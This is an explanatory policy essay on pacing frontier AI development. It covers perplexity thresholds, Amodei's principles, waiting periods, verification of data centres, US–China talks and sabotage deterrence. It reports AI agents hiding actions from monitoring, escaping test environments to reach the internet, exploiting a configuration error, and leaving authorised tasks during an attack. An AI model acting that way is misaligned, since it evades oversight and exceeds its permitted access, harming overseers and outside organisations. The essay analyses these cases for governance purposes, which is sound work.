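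where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a later model began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor AI better. He thinks AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

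A limit on perplexity has one advantage over a cap on computing power, because the cap weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. For this reason, Tenobrus of METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers perplexity a better basis for pacing, though perhaps not the right basis.

But companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two companies' models predict a passage equally well, both might have a total of 900 in the top line of the formula. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would score 0.90, while the one that splits it into 1,300 would score 0.69 and appear to have entered Pachocki's danger window. Dividing by the number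 of characters would fix this, but the companies would still need a shared text to test on, since OpenAI's figures come from its private code.

Perplexity also mainly reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI concedes that reasoning at length before answering makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop at 0.70 and keep improving its model in other ways.

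The decision-maker can be a weak point even when the measure is sound. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If five companies each finished four models a year and CAISI could run two six-week evaluations at a time, it could complete about 17 of the 20, and three models would be released without a finished evaluation. Blocking release until CAISI finished would close that gap, but then a shortage of government testers would limit the whole industry.

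The rival clause is the hardest part to write. Epoch AI's estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones has ranged from four to 14 months, so one strong Chinese model could briefly push the lead below the threshold. American companies would have reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, and Chinese companies that wanted the American limit to last could keep their best models private. A shrinking lead makes delay riskier but doesn't make the American model safer, so the sample rule shortens the restriction instead of ending it.

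### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. The first is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

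The evaluators matter most for making the other promises believable, because a company is more likely to slow down if it trusts that its competitors are doing the same. The early evidence on them is mixed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a way that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

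Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes what Anthropic has done on its own.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
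| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models | Agreed to an outside assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successors | Waits 14 days |
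| Pacing | Safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks |

Unlike the release hold, Amodei's principles would also restrict internal use, through the assessments and the speed limit. He wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and does not want complying with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits.

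### What a waiting period would slow

If every model has to help build the next one, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Companies now produce several frontier models a year, so a 14-day wait would limit them only if development became much faster.

A wait costs some progress even below that ceiling. Suppose a company finishes a model every 90 days, and each makes its research 20 per cent faster than the last one did. During the wait its researchers use the old model, and lose a sixth of the progress they would have made with the new one:

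1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 0.17

A company would then lose between nine and ten days of progress a year with a 14-day wait, and about 40 with a 60-day wait. If each model doubled the speed of research, it would lose about 28 and 120 days. (These figures ignore the way slower research further delays later models.) The rule therefore restrains a company most when self-improvement is strongest, which is an advantage over a fixed cap.

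METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That speedup comes from all the AI that Anthropic uses, so the newest model alone would add less.

Legislators would also have to define what counts as a new model. A company that updated one model every week might never have to wait, unless the law counted a large enough improvement as a new model.

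### Objections to pacing

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even 60 to 90 days is too fast, and nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant country joined. That question separates people who oppose a pause only because China might cheat from people who would oppose it anyway, whom better verification would not persuade.

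Westover and Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies could get official approval to continue dangerously. This objection also applies to the sample rule, because passing its test wouldn't prove that a model was safe. But a pause would be hard to end for the same reason, since if no test can show that a model is safe, a government has no evidence on which to let development resume.

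The charge of self-interest has become sharper. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that when Amodei and others called for pacing, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and xAI had raised $20 billion. Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. That is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Amodei promises to make passing his principles into law one of his top priorities. Anthropic's decision to support or not support a bill containing those principles will reveal more about its motives than either man's account of them. Its delays are somewhat better evidence of sincerity, since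 the company gave something up by delaying.

Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. American law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a pact among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google not to train models above a certain level could look like one. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statute would remove most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal. But laws take time, so he wants companies to develop voluntary standards in parallel, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

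Critics who fear for the American lead can cite the same figures as supporters of the wait. Unless Chinese companies waited too, the forty days of progress lost each year would erase about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as chip controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. On these figures, that is plausible for a year or two. It would be much less plausible if each model doubled the speed of research, because a 60-day wait could then use up most of the lead within two years.

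### How voluntary restraint has worked

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This in effect made its restraint depend on its rivals' progress, and Anthropic itself would judge both the danger and the size of its lead.

Companies nevertheless held back several times that year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the planned October release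 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September training pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, so the pause also helped people outside the company.

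Amodei moved the start of Anthropic's pretraining from November to January. He said that the autumn delay did not follow an incident, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

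This record is evidence that companies sometimes slow down without a law, and that they sometimes make use of the time. But the pauses in training lasted only days or weeks, and the companies decided when to end them. No company has stopped training for six months while a competitor pulled ahead. Anthropic chose 14 days, though its chief executive recommends at least 60 for everyone, which suggests that a company will do much less alone than it would if its rivals did the same.

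### What inspectors can verify about data centres

A limit that bound American and Chinese companies equally would remove much of the competitive pressure, provided each government could detect cheating. A large training run is difficult to hide. A common recent AI chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁷ operations that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips

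With cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which adds up to about 400 megawatts, the average demand of more than 300,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a site that size and its power lines, and sales records give some idea of how many chips are inside. More efficient chips will reduce the number needed, so an agreement would have to update its thresholds.

A photograph or an electricity bill can't show whether the chips in a building are training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors on site could learn more, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. They could also ask for copies of a model saved at different points in training, then rerun a short stretch to check whether the owner had described the work honestly.

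Limits on automated research are much harder to verify because the experiments can be small. A thousand chips draw about 1.4 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centres, yet experiments on them might reveal a method that halves the computing power needed for the next model. Inspectors also could not rule out that someone had kept a copy of the weights or hidden smuggled chips in an undeclared building.

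Inspections also expose secrets. If American companies withhold information from American evaluators, they will be even less willing to share it with Chinese ones, and Chinese companies have the same reasons to object to American inspectors. The inspectors might have to use sealed equipment that reports only whether a run exceeded the limit, and both governments would have to trust that equipment.

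### The US–China talks

Washington and Beijing have started with something far less ambitious. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on AI, which would meet by November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later outlined exchanges on testing advanced models before release and preserving human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was operating.

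Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer the call.

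But a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with an attack that began on 11 July, so an American official asked about it in the first week could honestly have denied any American involvement. The channel would work better alongside a rule requiring companies to report quickly when agents went missing or left their tasks.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist" regulation, and details of the channel were still expected in the following days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An official writing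 a rule in late 2026 can therefore plan for some exchange of information, but not for matching limits.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that needs no agreement between states. Each state watches the others' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any bid for dominance. The sabotage might start with hacking and extend to physical attacks on data centres.

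Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a similar situation in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. They argue that the situation stays stable only if countries can see and disrupt one another's projects. Security would have to keep terrorists from getting the models but still let foreign governments in. Frontier training is fairly visible today, but if companies came to rely on better methods and fewer chips, a rival might notice a breakthrough too late.

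It might also see one that wasn't there. Assume that in a given year there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. An intelligence service would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is correct is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

With these invented figures, nearly three-quarters of the attacks that followed an alarm would hit a project that posed no such threat. Its owner would probably retaliate, and might not know whether a foreign government, a criminal or its own malfunctioning agents had caused the damage. Bombing a data centre would probably count as an act of war, while hacking that slowed a project by a few weeks might not.

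Sabotage could delay AI development if talks failed and one country seemed about to gain permanent dominance. But using it routinely to control the pace of AI would require intelligence services to judge other countries' research more accurately than the companies' own staff sometimes can.

### Which dangers each route leaves open

Barnett and Scher compare four futures. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then use them until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies developing AI under little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down as described above. Bad lock-in means harmful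 conditions that nobody can reverse, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks loss of control is unlikely would lower most of the ratings in the first column. Light-Touch would then look much better, though it would still leave dangerous models available to terrorists. The ratings for a halt also depend on countries keeping to it. If China secretly kept developing AI, the United States could face the Chinese dominance that opponents of strict rules fear.

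The National Project shows most clearly how reducing one danger can raise others. A government that kept the best models to itself could deny them to terrorists, but it would give foreign rivals more reason to attack and give its own leaders more power that they could abuse. Threat of Sabotage also keeps models from terrorists, but it carries a high risk of war.

A country doesn't have to commit to one of these futures now. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, want the United States to take steps now that would let it slow automated research later, and that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support international work on the necessary tools. Barnett and Scher also want countries to build the Off Switch before they agree to use it. Fist and Khan are much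 more optimistic about AI than Barnett and Scher, so the two pairs could still disagree about when to slow down. A government could also abuse the power to stop AI development everywhere, which may be one reason to rate the risk of lock-in as medium even in the future that Barnett and Scher prefer.

### Signs that a rule is failing

An official who adopts a conditional rule needs to know which changes should prompt a review. Most warning signs have more than one explanation.

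| Sign | When it suggests the rule is too lax | When it suggests the rule is too strict | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More incidents | Agents leave their assigned tasks more often per million runs | Attackers break into hospitals that are still waiting for better tools | Companies search harder and report more |
| A shrinking lag | Rivals copy or steal American models faster | American models improve more slowly | One unusually strong Chinese release |
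| Users move to unrestricted models | Little or nothing | Customers leave because of delays, checks or refusals | Foreign models are cheaper |
| Unused time | Companies run more agents in poorly sealed tests | The delay costs months and produces no safety work | The work is real but hard to count |

Since July 2026, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number partly reflects a broad review of past activity, so it doesn't show that the agents behaved worse after July than before. The number of incidents per million runs, with incidents defined the same way each year, would be more useful.

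When the lag shrinks, the official should check which side changed pace. If American models are improving as fast as before, the limit has not caused the change, and the remedy is better security or stronger defences against copying. If American progress has slowed while Chinese progress has not, the limit is probably the cause. A change of a month or so is too small to act on because the estimates vary so widely.

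Total downloads of Chinese models are a poor guide to whether a rule drives dangerous users away, because most people who download them want a cheap model. Better evidence would come from customers whom American companies had refused or suspended, and from the tools that investigators found after real attacks. If attackers increasingly used open-weight models soon after a new access rule, while ordinary customers did not switch, the rule might be making attackers harder for the authorities to monitor without much limiting what they can do.

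Counting repairs can be a misleading way to judge how companies use a delay. Anthropic's 18,000 fixes could include thousands of trivial ones. Evaluators could learn more by attacking a company's monitoring before the delay and again at the end of it. If they could hide an agent's actions as easily the second time, the company would have gained little from the delay.
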